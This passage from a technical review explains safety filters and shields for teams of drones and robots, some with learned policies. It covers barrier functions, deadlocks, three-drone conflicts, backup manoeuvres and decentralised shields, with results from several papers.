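In the second row, the central program pushes the hovering drone B backwards to make room for A. This is the smallest total change, but it may surprise whoever wanted B to hover. The split version leaves B in place and slows A to half the closing speed that would have been safe. In the third row, A is following B and the gap is not shrinking, but the split version still slows A because A's share of the constraint doesn't account for B moving away. With this barrier, A would have to drop back to 6 metres behind B before it could follow at 1 metre per second.

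Each robot can also ignore teammates that are far enough away. Wang and colleagues derive a distance beyond which two robots meet their constraint whatever they do, given limits on speed and acceleration. That distance is about 5.2 metres for robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second, a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a minimum separation of 2 metres and a typical filter setting. Only a limited number of robots can safely fit within that distance, so each robot's program stays small however large the team grows.

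### What the robots did

The tests used a steering rule designed to cause collisions. Twenty simulated robots stood on a circle, and each headed straight for the opposite point, so without a filter they would all have met in the middle. With either version of the filter, every robot arrived without a collision, but the robots with split constraints moved much more slowly near each other. The published snapshots run to time step 1,000 for the central version and 5,000 for the split one, though the split run also used different steering gains, which probably account for some of the difference.

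Wang and colleagues then tested the split version on real robots. Eight small wheeled robots swapped places in a confined space, and all of them had cleared the crowded middle after about 15 seconds. In a second experiment, a leader-follower formation of five robots travelled past fixed obstacles, and the filter distorted the formation near them to prevent collisions. Both experiments used ground robots moving in two dimensions, and Wang and colleagues report no collision rate over repeated trials. The filter also modelled each robot as a point that can accelerate in any direction, so a second controller had to make the wheeled robots approximate that motion.

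In a separate paper, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) applied barrier filters to quadrotors and tested them in flight on a team of five palm-sized drones. Quadrotors are harder to filter because they must tilt before they can move sideways, which adds steps between a motor command and a change in distance.

Of these early applications, *The Robotarium* (2016) is the closest to the problem of an opaque policy. It describes a laboratory of small robots that outside researchers operate remotely with their own programs. Because this code may be unsafe, the laboratory runs every program through the same kind of filter, which changes the users' commands only when a collision is imminent. Ten of the robots swapped positions with the filter running.

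### When drones command acceleration

The derivation so far assumed that a drone can change its velocity instantly. A real drone has mass, so its controller in effect chooses an acceleration. The distance between two drones depends on their positions, and its rate of change also depends on their velocities. An acceleration command does not instantly change positions or velocities, so the filter cannot enforce ḣ ≥ −αh by adjusting that command.

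The usual remedy applies the same idea twice, in what is called a higher-order barrier. Rahmadiansah's version starts by defining a second quantity,

ψ = ḣ + α₁h

which is positive as long as the drones are closing more slowly than the original condition permits. The filter then limits how fast ψ may fall:

ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ

Written out in terms of h, this becomes

ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

The acceleration command appears linearly in ḧ, so the filter remains a quadratic program. The condition keeps ψ non-negative, which in turn keeps h non-negative. The proof requires both quantities to be non-negative when the flight starts and the program to have a solution at every moment.

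Suppose the two drones are again 3 metres apart, with α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1 per second. If they are closing head-on at 0.4 metres per second, the condition requires them to slow their approach by 0.1 metres per second squared, or 0.05 each. At 2 metres per second, it requires 2.5 metres per second squared. If each drone can accelerate at no more than 1 metre per second squared, their combined limit is 2, so the program has no solution. The drones can still avoid a breach by braking fully, which takes exactly the 1 metre they have to spare. At 2.5 metres per second they would need about 1.6 metres, so no permitted command could prevent a breach. A breach may therefore be avoidable even when the program has no solution, but the guarantee no longer holds in either case.

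Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building the brakes into the barrier. For a pair whose combined maximum acceleration is A, they use

h = √(2A(d − D)) − (closing speed)

where D is the minimum separation. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time, and in the example it is 2 metres per second. (They also let h fall at a rate proportional to its cube, which gives the robots more freedom when h is large.) *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) had already put each robot's own acceleration limit into the central program.

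This is enough for two robots but not for a larger group. Each pair's barrier depends on both robots being able to brake fully for each other. A drone with neighbours closing in from the left and right cannot push away from both, and its optimization program may have no solution.

One response is to let the program violate the condition at a large penalty, as Gadipudi and colleagues do for simulated robots that command acceleration. The program then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. Wang and colleagues instead design a stricter barrier, under which every robot can always brake to a standstill without hitting another. If a robot's program has no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can and waits until one appears. They prove that a robot that starts safe then stays safe. In a simulated encounter between two robots, the stricter barrier changed the commands for 5.4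 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary split version. A third version, which can loosen its constraints while h is positive, changed them for only 2.9 seconds, but its program is not guaranteed to have a solution. Braking to a standstill works for a quadrotor but not for a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in flight.

In Rahmadiansah's simulations of a single quadrotor among circular obstacles, a barrier filter kept the drone out of the protected zone around each obstacle, which it had entered by up to 1.59 metres without the filter. The smallest clearance from the zone was between 0 and 1 millimetre. A filter that changes commands as little as possible lets the drone reach the edge of the zone whenever its route leads there, so the zone must include all the margin for wind, delay and sensor error, which the simulations leave out.

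### Filters inside the training of a team

Wang and colleagues' robots followed hand-written steering rules. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) puts a filter on each agent while a team is learning. It was a response to the centralised shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, which is of little use when some moving objects do not cooperate or messages arrive late.

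Each agent uses two kinds of barrier. For teammates, it uses the pair barrier of Wang and colleagues, which assumes that both agents brake. For obstacles, it uses a version that assumes only the agent itself brakes. A small program combines the barriers and corrects the learned command. The learning algorithm is MADDPG, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also used for their four-agent tasks.

In the simulation, two agents patrolled a walled square with three obstacles, and one of them also had to visit five checkpoints in order. Over five training runs of 5,000 episodes each, the agents without filters had 12,634 collisions and the filtered agents had none. The filtered agents also earned a high reward from the start, whereas the others took about 3,200 episodes to settle. But the reward was mostly for keeping their distance, so much of it came from the filter, and the result is weak evidence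 that filters speed up learning a task.

The experiment also used only two agents, so it could not test the crowded situations in which the programs have no solution. Cai and colleagues' formulation needs more information than the split constraint, because each agent has to know the accelerations of nearby agents as well as their positions and velocities. If two drones decide at the same moment, each can at best use the other's last acceleration, which may be about to change.

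### Barriers that a network learns

Finding a valid h by hand is difficult for anything more complicated than points with limited acceleration, so several groups train a neural network to represent h. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) gave each agent a learned barrier that depends only on the agent's state and what it observes nearby, and proved that the whole team is safe if every agent satisfies its barrier conditions.

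*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses one learned barrier function for teams of any size. The function is a graph neural network, which takes a set of objects and the links between them, so the number of neighbours can change from moment to moment. For each drone, the network receives the relative positions of teammates and of the points where lidar beams hit obstacles, and it outputs a single number, h. It weights each neighbour, and in the tests the weight faded to zero as the neighbour approached the limit of sensing range. This matters because the proof requires that h not jump when a drone comes into view. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a function meets the barrier condition for every drone, it keeps a team of any size safe.

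A second network is the policy. Both networks train together, on flights by eight simulated drones:

1. The current policy flies, and the program checks what happens after each state. A state counts as safe if the next 32 steps (one step in the simplest environment) bring no collision, and as unsafe if it is itself a collision. The remaining states get no label.
2. The barrier network learns to output positive numbers for safe states and negative ones for unsafe states, and to meet the condition on ḣ along the flights.
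3. At the same time, a central quadratic program uses the barrier learned so far to correct a simple steering rule that flies each drone towards its goal, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected commands.

GCBF+ produces a new policy, and only that policy runs in flight. It is not a wrapper in the sense used so far, because no program checks each command before it reaches the motors.

Zhang and colleagues trained on eight drones and tested on up to 1,024. Their safety rate, the share of drones that never collide during a run, stayed above 80 per cent when more than 1,000 drones shared the space that had held eight. That is a good result for the method, but at 80 per cent, about 205 drones in a team of 1,024 would hit something. In less crowded tests with 128 obstacles, over 98 per cent of drones in teams of 256 and 1,024 arrived without a collision. In simulations with realistic quadrotor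 or car dynamics, the share was somewhat over 55 per cent.

Barriers written by hand did worse overall, though not always on safety. With a cautious setting (α = 0.1), the split version was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer drones reached their goals. With α = 1, the commands hit the drones' acceleration limits and the safety rate fell. The version by Wang and colleagues that brakes when its program has no solution kept nearly 100 per cent of drones safe, but few reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its few collisions came from the simulation's discrete time steps, which the proof does not account for. With GCBF+, too, fewer drones reached their goals as the space became more crowded, because it cannot resolve stalls between drones.

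Six palm-sized quadrotors swapped positions in 32 real-world trials without a collision. If the trials were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Eight more trials with large fixed obstacles also succeeded. A laptop simulated the lidar readings and computed the commands using an external positioning system, so these flights tested the policy's decisions but not whether it can run on a drone's own sensors and computer.

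The theorem about teams of any size covers functions that meet the barrier condition in every state. Training checks the condition only in the states it samples, and the labels come from a limited look-ahead using the policy at that point in training. When Zhang and colleagues cut the look-ahead to four steps, the safety rate dropped. The policy also imitates the program's safe commands without reproducing them exactly. The condition for one drone depends on what its neighbours do, so it holds only if they fly the same policy, which an intruder or a damaged teammate will not.

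An engineer can check the barrier of Wang and colleagues with algebra, given a model of the robots. In GCBF+, by Zhang and colleagues, the safety component is itself a neural network. They write that formally verifying their networks is difficult, if not impossible, so the evidence for the safety component is again a sample of flights. This weakens part of the original argument for shields, which was that a certifier had to examine only the shield.

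## 2021–2026: What happens to the team when one drone is blocked

In the earlier example of two pursuers closing a pincer, a wrapper halts one of them, drone A, at the edge of a keep-out zone. This also changes the commands of the other, drone B, because the halt changes the input to B's network and B's own filter reacts. If each drone enforces half of the barrier constraint from the last section, with a minimum separation of 2 metres and α = 0.5, and B is flying towards A at 0.8 metres per second, B's filter starts to slow it when the two are 5.2 metres apart, even though A is hovering.

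If the models are right, the proofs in the last two sections guarantee that A stays out of the zone and that the drones stay 2 metres apart. Arithmetic shows that B will slow down. But nobody knows what B's network will propose when A is motionless and a filter is overriding B's commands. B may continue alone, wait or turn away. The evader may well escape on A's side, but that is a guess.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this last step. In one simulation, three small quadrotors had to pass through two shared waypoints and then reach their own landing points. Every policy used a barrier filter during testing, but only some had trained with it. A policy trained with the filter reached 2.78 of its 3 waypoints on average, compared with 2.14 for one trained without it. Neither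 policy's reward included a safety penalty.

Choi and colleagues also flew the task with three real Crazyflies, palm-sized quadrotors. When the policy had been trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from teammates passing the first waypoint. That drone missed the waypoint and had to come round again, so the team took 25.29 seconds. With a policy trained using the full method, described below, the team took 12.95 seconds. The researchers give one time per policy, with no spread over repeated flights.

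A policy trained without the filter may also fly closer to its teammates, so the filter blocks it more often. In the simulation, this policy had several teammates within a metre in 16.2 per cent of the recorded data, against 11.8 per cent for the policy trained with the filter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more frequent blocking from the effect of responding badly to it. However, Gadipudi and colleagues point out that training with the filter keeps near-collision states out of the training data, so a gust or an intruder can still push the team into a situation that was missing from its training.

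### The head-on stall

A barrier filter makes the smallest possible change to a command at each moment, but a series of these changes can leave a drone permanently stuck.

Take two drones 10 metres apart that have to swap positions. Each policy always proposes 1 metre per second straight towards its goal, and the filter again requires 2 metres of separation with α = 0.5. The filter does nothing for the first two seconds. At 6 metres it starts to slow the approach, and t seconds after that the distance between the drones is

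d = 2 + 4e^(−0.5t)

After 5 seconds, the drones are 2.33 metres apart and each is moving at 0.08 metres per second. After 10 seconds, they are within 3 centimetres of the limit and moving forward at 7 millimetres per second. They face each other 6 metres short of their goals, while both policies still propose full speed. This is a deadlock, a state in which every drone obeys its rules and none can make progress. It happens because the filter corrects only motion along the line between the drones, and neither policy proposes motion in any other direction.

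Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that two robots deadlock if they start on the line joining their goals and have to pass each other. In their model, each robot heads for its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and its safety filter enforces half of the pair's constraint. At first neither filter intervenes, then one does, then both, and the gap between the robots shrinks to exactly the safety margin. The result holds for any ratio of speed to remaining distance, so making one drone head for its goal faster does not help. Three robots at the corners of a triangle, each heading for the point opposite, also deadlock if their settings are identical. In a laboratory test, three small wheeled robots stalled until a person intervened.

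Perfect symmetry seems unlikely outdoors. If the line between the two stalled drones is one degree off their direction of flight, each proposed command has a small sideways part, which the filter does not change, and the drones start to slide around each other. With proposed speeds of 1 metre per second and 2 metres between them, they are side by side in just under 5 seconds.

But a policy that also keeps to a lane can remain stuck. If each drone corrects sideways drift by flying back at 2 metres per second for every metre it has drifted, the correction is stronger than the tendency to slide past. The drones then return to the head-on position from any angle below 60 degrees, so ordinary gusts will not free them.

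Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such traps exist for one vehicle and a round obstacle. An equilibrium is a point where the vehicle comes to rest, and if it is asymptotically stable, the vehicle returns to it after a small disturbance. Their controller combines the barrier with a goal function, which it tries to reduce and which is zero at the goal. In their example, an obstacle of radius 1.5 units lies 3 units north of the goal, and the goal function weights east–west errors six times as heavily as north–south ones. Vehicles coming from the north come to rest against the obstacle's north side. Even a vehicle that starts 4 units east and 4 units north of the goal, well clear of the obstacle, never reaches the goal. The trap is stable because the contours of the goal function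 curve more sharply there than the edge of the obstacle.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a filter added to a controller that would always reach its goal without the filter. They prove that the filter can add resting points only on the edge of the safe set. The positions of these points do not depend on the choice of h or α, so adjusting either one cannot remove them. For a vehicle in the plane with one bounded obstacle, and with the filter's other parameters suitably set, the number of added resting points is always odd. If it is 2l − 1, then l of them are saddle points, which draw the vehicle in from some directions and release it in others. A single resting point is a saddle, so almost any disturbance frees the vehicle. If there are three, two are saddles and the third is a trap.

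The example of Reis and colleagues matches this count. If a plain filter corrects a vehicle flying straight down their goal function, the vehicle has three resting points: the trap on the north side and a saddle about 66 degrees to either side of it. If the function weights all directions equally, only the north point remains, and it becomes a saddle.

Mestres and colleagues also construct an obstacle for which a stable trap exists with any goal-reaching controller. Retraining would not remove that trap, at least for policies whose command depends only on the current state. A policy with memory could in principle detect that the drone had stopped and change its command. The counts of resting points apply to one vehicle in the plane, and two drones have twice as many coordinates. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives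 conditions for unwanted resting points when several barriers, which may overlap, apply at once.

### Getting unstuck, and what it costs

The simplest remedy adds a sideways component to the command. Wang and colleagues put small disturbances into their controllers for this purpose, and Gadipudi and colleagues use a sideways term in the controller from which their policy learns evasive moves. Both drones must follow the same convention. If each moves to its own right, they pass, but if one moves to its right and the other to its left, they remain face to face. The drones also need room beside the lane. Grover and colleagues add that robots may fall back into deadlock after a small nudge.

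Reis and colleagues instead rotate the goal function as the vehicle nears the obstacle, so that its pull never lines up with the obstacle's push. They prove that this removes every resting point from the edge of obstacles such as circles. But the method needs an explicit goal function, which a neural policy does not provide. Beyond the proof, they tested the method only in simulations with one vehicle.

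A second approach gives one drone priority. *LiveNet* (2024) projects each robot's path forward at its current heading and speed. If two paths cross, it calculates when each robot will reach the crossing point. The robot due first goes ahead, and the other yields. The lower-priority drone bears the whole delay, and the order depends on an accurate prediction. If a learned policy turns a drone mid-manoeuvre, the order may reverse. Two drones due at almost the same moment, with slightly different measurements, might also calculate different orders.

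A drone can also detect the deadlock and leave it. Grover and colleagues define deadlock as the filter outputting zero while the controller still proposes motion. The test needs a threshold, because the two drones in the example never quite stop. Grover and colleagues designed a controller that leads robots out of deadlock and tested it on two and three simulated robots and on real wheeled ones. Their review also describes a planner from 2001 that has stalled robots propose alternative paths until one resolves the conflict. For two interchangeable drones, a planner could swap the goals. All of these methods act after the team has lost time, and a pursuit team may lose its target while it waits. For a learned policy, the detour also has to come from a separate program.

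Some stalls arise because each drone adjusts only its own command. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, compared several filters in random simulated encounters. Filters that adjusted only their own vehicle's command were worse at reaching the destination without long detours or gridlock than those that considered every vehicle's command. One filter estimated the other vehicles' commands and corrected its estimate by watching what they did. Without any communication, it performed as well as a central program. This presumably depends on how predictable the other vehicles are, and a team of learned policies reacting to its own filters may be harder to predict.

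### Three drones in a line

In a deadlock, each drone still has a permitted command, even if it is only to stop, but a drone caught between two others may have none.

Let drone B hover between A and C, 3 metres from each. A and C both fly towards B at 2 metres per second. The minimum separation is again 2 metres, and each drone can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. Take A and B alone. If A brakes while B accelerates away, the gap closes by exactly the 1 metre available, and no breach occurs. The same is true of C and B alone. But B would have to accelerate away from A and from C, which lie in opposite directions. If it stays where it is, A needs 2 metres to stop and ends up only 1 metre from B. Dodging sideways does not help in time, because B moves only half a metre in the first second and A is then about 1.6 metres away. B's optimisation program has no solution, although each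 of its pair constraints has one. (A shield that works on discrete actions can run out of permitted moves in the same way.)

Control engineers call a state a leaky corner when it lies inside the safe set of every pair but outside the safe set of the group. Choi and colleagues give an example with air taxis. Two taxis on converging courses avoid each other with their filters on. When a third joins, the taxis fail to stay separated, even though every pair starts in a safe state and all three try to avoid one another.

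The direct solution would be to compute the safe set for three vehicles together. Five numbers describe a pair of air taxis: their relative position in two dimensions, their relative heading and their two speeds. Computing the safe set for a pair took less than an hour on one graphics card. Describing three taxis takes nine numbers. A grid with 50 points for each number has about 312 million states for a pair and about 2 quadrillion for three.

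A filter can have no solution even for a single pair of drones if it can't change the command that would keep them apart. *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (Yago Nieto, Anahory Simoes and Colombo, 2026) filters only the total thrust of each quadrotor, which acts along the drone's own vertical axis. When two level drones approach each other at the same height, their thrust points up and the line between them is horizontal. Changing the thrust can't slow the approach until the drones tilt, and the filter does not control tilt.

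### Hovering, circling and manoeuvres checked in advance

When no permitted command is near the proposed one, the wrapper has to substitute something else. The obvious default for a quadrotor is to hover, which requires no knowledge of the policy or the mission. But a moving drone has to brake first, and whether it can brake safely depends on its speed and on what its neighbours do meanwhile. In the example above, A comes too close to B even though B is already hovering.

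A fixed-wing aircraft has no such default, because its wings produce too little lift below a certain speed. The air taxis simulated by Choi and colleagues, which fly on their wings, can't go slower than 30 metres per second. They cruise at 57 and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so slowing to the minimum takes 27 seconds and nearly 1.2 kilometres. Circling is a possible default, but they can turn at only 0.1 radians per second, so the tightest circle at minimum speed has a radius of 300 metres and takes about a minute. Each aircraft then needs a clear area 600 metres across, plus the separation from its neighbours.

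A safer substitute is a backup manoeuvre that the wrapper checks before the drone needs it. Zhang and Bastani applied this idea to learned teams in 2019 in *MAMPS* (multi-agent model predictive shielding). The wrapper accepts the learned policy's proposed action only if it can show that a backup policy could keep the team safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The wrapper therefore has to keep a known safe backup available, rather than find a new solution at every moment.

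Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, use the idea for mixed teams, in which some robots can turn on the spot and others steer like cars or can't reverse. The backup is to brake to a standstill within each robot's own limits. At each update, the filter does the following:

1. An ordinary barrier filter proposes a command for each robot, and the program also computes each robot's braking command.
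2. The program groups robots that are close to one another, directly or through a chain of neighbours.
3. For each group, it tries the proposed commands first, then mixtures with a growing share of braking, down to full braking.
4. For each mixture, it simulates one step and then lets every pair in the group brake to rest. It accepts the first mixture for which every pair stays far enough apart throughout and does not close too fast.

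Full braking always passes if the previous state passed, because it continues a manoeuvre the program has already checked. The safety proof is therefore again by induction. It assumes that any two robots can still brake safely when they first come within the filter's range, and it shows safety at each update but not between updates.

This also removes the conflict in the line of three. Under the pair constraints, B had to move one way for A and the opposite way for C. With a fixed backup, B's only manoeuvre is to stay put, and both checks use it. At 2 metres per second, A would have to start braking at least 4 metres from B, so the group would never enter a state where B has no safe move.

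In simulation, Kim and colleagues sent up to 30 robots to random goals in an 11 by 11 metre square, with 50 trials for each team size. The table shows the results for 30 robots. A robot counts as arriving if it reaches its goal within 50 seconds, even if it came too close to another robot on the way.

| Filter | Robots that arrived | Trials with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter alone | 90.2% | 86% |
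| Backup filter, same braking model for every robot | 75.8% | 28% |
| Backup filter, each robot's own braking model | 85.6% | 0% |

The full method had no breach in any of its 150 trials, as the theorem predicts. But the share of robots that arrived fell as the space filled up, from 98 per cent with 10 robots to 92 with 20 and 85.6 with 30. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the missing robots had stalled or were just late, but they state that the filter does not guarantee deadlock-free progress. Standing still always passes the check, and nothing in the filter makes a stopped group start again.

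In one of their experiments, each robot chose its own mixture of proposed command and braking instead of sharing one across the group. Each robot then checked its pairs as if its neighbours had chosen the same mixture, which they often had not. The robots' combined commands failed the backup check in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and in 26 of 50 with 30. With a shared mixture, this never happened, but full braking rose from 0.7 to 8.6 per cent of the robots' steps during close encounters. When the mixture is shared, a single pair that needs to brake slows every robot connected to it, including those in no danger. Sharing also requires communication, since the robots in a group have to combine their checks before any of them moves.

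Kim and colleagues then tested the filter on five wheeled robots that had to cross a shared central area at up to 0.3 metres per second. All five reached their goals, whereas the barrier filter alone led to a collision. They did not test aircraft. The proof relies on the robots coming to rest, after which the distances between them no longer change, so it would need a different ending for fixed-wing drones, which cannot stop in flight. Having two aircraft circle at the same rate could replace stopping if the program checks a full lap, although wind would move the circles.

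### Keeping the third drone away

Backup manoeuvres stop the group before a conflict becomes unavoidable. Choi and colleagues try to make such conflicts rare by training the team to avoid them. Their design has three layers.

The learned policy is the outermost of three layers. Its reward includes a penalty when more than one other drone is inside a certain distance, called the potential conflict range. The penalty grows with how far the neighbours are inside the range and how fast they are approaching. A single neighbour incurs no penalty, because a filter can handle one pair. The second layer, a prioritisation step, finds the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger. The last layer, a barrier filter, corrects the command for that neighbour alone, using a barrier computed from the pair's exact safe set.

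The researchers left the filter off for the first half of training and then switched it on with a safety distance that grew from zero to its full value. They found that a filter at full strength from the start made policies too cautious to learn the task well.

The conflict range is calculated so that a drone can avoid any neighbour outside it, whatever that neighbour does. Choi and colleagues prove that if every pair is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is inside the range, the drone and its neighbours have actions that keep that drone safe. The drone cooperates with the one close neighbour, and the others can stay away from both. But the proof considers only one drone's conflicts, and its neighbours may be in conflict with each other, so the guarantee covers only pairs.

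The prioritisation step has a similar limit. In the line of three, B has to choose whether to cooperate with A or C. If it chooses A, C's filter still assumes that B will do its part for C, even though B won't.

In a simulated test with eight quadrotors starting and ending in two lines, the layered method had no near-collisions over 25 episodes, and every drone reached its goal. Drones were too close together in 9.1 per cent of the recorded data with a method that learns its barrier, and in 8.8 per cent with a hand-written barrier that ignores acceleration limits. All three methods had been nearly perfect with the four drones used in training.

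The contribution of the conflict penalty is less clear. In the three-drone waypoint task, the policy trained with the filter but without the penalty reached 2.78 waypoints and the full method reached 2.71, a difference well within the spread. With six drones, the full method was ahead, 2.42 to 2.33. For quadrotors, most of the improvement seems to come from training with the filter on.

The penalty mattered more for air taxis, which can't stop. The simulations used two traffic patterns over the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 457 metres). Eight aircraft merged into a single corridor in one pattern, and sixteen flew along two crossing corridors in the other. The columns headed "too close" give the share of the recorded data in which two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart.

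| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method was fastest in both patterns, but the aircraft still sometimes came too close to each other, as might be expected since the method has no guarantee for groups. In the crossing pattern, aircraft trained with the filter but no penalty spent more than twice as long too close together as those trained with neither. The policy may have learned to fly into crowded airspace and rely on the filter, which can handle only one neighbour at a time.

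All of these simulations are confined to a horizontal plane, so no aircraft could climb out of a conflict, and in the Crazyflie flights a motion-capture system supplied positions that the drones would otherwise have had to sense. The conflict range is 1 metre for Crazyflies, which have to stay half a metre apart, and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis, which have to stay 670 metres apart. Four slow quadrotors spread evenly around an evader at 1.4 metres would be about 2 metres from their nearest teammates and could close the ring without a penalty. Fixed-wing aircraft like these taxis, converging on one point, would incur the penalty more than a kilometre from it.

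## 2022–2026: Shields for drones that cannot consult each other

The backup filter of Kim and colleagues works only if nearby robots can combine their checks before any of them moves. A centralised shield must communicate with the whole team at every time step. If a building blocks the radio link or someone jams it, the drones have to act without the result of these checks.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) showed how a team can do without these messages. A centralised shield is computed before take-off and split into one shield per drone, and each drone uses only its own shield in flight.

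### Two conditions for splitting a shield

A drone needs messages partly because the safety of its action can depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must choose a certain action, which no agent can obey alone. To remove the dependence, each drone needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination that the drones could draw from their lists has to be safe. If Lᵢ is drone i's list and C is the set of joint actions that the centralised shield permits in the current state, the condition is

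L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ ⊆ C

The left-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations that take one action from each list. Melcer and colleagues call a centralised shield Cartesian if its permitted set is such a product. Each drone can then have its full list without the team losing any permitted combination.

The drones also have to agree on the shield's state. The water tank's shield has to count how long the valve has stayed in one setting. A centralised shield for several agents updates such a count from their joint action, but a single agent may not observe what the others did. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, several agents each control a valve, and water sometimes fails to flow through an open one. An agent that sees no flow from its neighbour's valve cannot tell whether the valve is closed, so it may not know the current count. Two agents could then be using lists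 for different states, and a combination of actions drawn from those lists might be unsafe. A shield is unambiguous if each agent can work out the next state without knowing what the others did. A shield whose state depends only on the drones' positions is unambiguous if all the drones observe the same positions.

### A gap that only one drone may enter

Suppose drones A and B hover in front of a gap in a wall, and only one may enter at a time. Each can wait or go. With A's action written first, the safe pairs are (wait, wait), (go, wait) and (wait, go). These pairs do not form a Cartesian product, because if each drone's list of allowed actions includes "go", then (go, go) is also allowed.

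A cautious engineer might permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Only waiting meets this condition for either drone, so (wait, wait) is the only joint action left. The drones never collide, but neither gets through the gap.

The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues keeps more. For each state of the centralised shield and each observation possible there, it does the following:

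1. It picks any safe joint action. Each drone's list starts with that drone's part of it.
2. It takes an action that is missing from one drone's list and works out every new combination that adding it would create with the other drones' lists.
3. It adds the action if all these combinations are safe and if each possible next observation still corresponds to only one next shield state. Otherwise it rejects the action.
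4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried every action of every drone.

At the gap, the algorithm might start from (wait, wait). Adding "go" to A's list creates (go, wait), which is safe. Adding "go" to B's list would then create (wait, go) and (go, go). Since (go, go) is unsafe, the algorithm leaves "go" off B's list. A may wait or go, but B has to wait. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent right of way. If the algorithm had tried B's actions first, B would have had right of way. The choice of agent is arbitrary and does not affect safety.

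The lists now allow two of the three safe pairs. The missing pair, (wait, go), matters if A's policy favours waiting, perhaps to watch for an evader on this side of the wall. B then has to wait too, even though the gap is empty. Later work on contracts between drones tries to recover such pairs. An engineer could instead add a shared clock to the shield's state and give A right of way on even seconds and B on odd ones, but the drones' clocks would have to stay synchronised.

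The lists are safe because the first combination is safe and the algorithm checks every addition. They are never empty, because a centralised shield permits at least one joint action in every state the team can reach. If the centralised shield is both Cartesian and unambiguous, the split shields are as permissive as possible. Otherwise the algorithm guarantees only one joint action per state, though it usually finds more. The safety guarantee assumes that every drone runs its shield. If A has right of way, B is safe from A's choices but not necessarily from an intruder in the gap.

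### Why the general problem may be undecidable

Melcer and colleagues warn that finding the best set of separate shields directly, without first building a centralised one, may be undecidable in some cases, which means that no program could always stop with the right answer.

A centralised shield can be computed with a finite search because the current game state contains everything that matters for the future. When drones have separate views, however, the right action for one can depend on what the other has observed and how it has reacted since the start of the flight. The number of possible histories grows without limit, and there may be no finite summary that captures everything the drones need.

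The classic 1990 proof shows that no method can always decide whether controllers with separate views can obey a given rule. In outline, it constructs a rule that two controllers can obey only by reproducing the run of a chosen computer program, without either knowing which step the other has reached. Such a method could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

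The result matters less when all drones observe the same safety-relevant facts, as the 2022 method assumes. Then, if a centralised shield exists, separate shields exist too, because the drones can always follow one prescribed safe joint action per state. The hard part is finding permissive ones. When drones observe different things, it can be undecidable whether separate shields exist at all.

### What the split cost in tests

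Melcer and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to swap positions on the four grid maps used by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. Their shield used only the agents' relative positions, so one shield served all four maps. A laptop computed the centralised version in about five minutes and split it in under 30 seconds.

Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. The centralised shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and the split version allowed 22.07. In a second task, where agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages may understate how much splitting the shield restricts agents in practice, because shields don't need to restrict agents that are far apart, and the lost actions are concentrated where agents are close together. When two agents can reach the same cell, the split shields let at most one of them move into it.

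In the momentum task, the agents had to trade places without colliding or straying more than 10 units apart in either direction. The table gives the average score after training, from random starting positions, with safety violations per 100 test episodes in brackets.

| Task | Centralised shield | Split shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map | 78.6 (0) | 76.1 (0) | 83.6 (2.0) |
| MIT map | 82.6 (0) | 83.2 (0) | 81.4 (0.4) |
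| Pentagon map | 88.4 (0) | 80.3 (0) | 89.1 (0.9) |
| SUNY map | 78.1 (0) | 73.1 (0) | 77.3 (0.4) |
| Momentum, agents observe speeds | 94.6 (0) | 94.6 (0) | 93.7 (2.8) |
| Momentum, agents observe positions only | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. That is fair overall, but on the Pentagon and SUNY maps the split shields scored lower by more than twice the standard error, so splitting a shield seems likely to lower scores somewhat.

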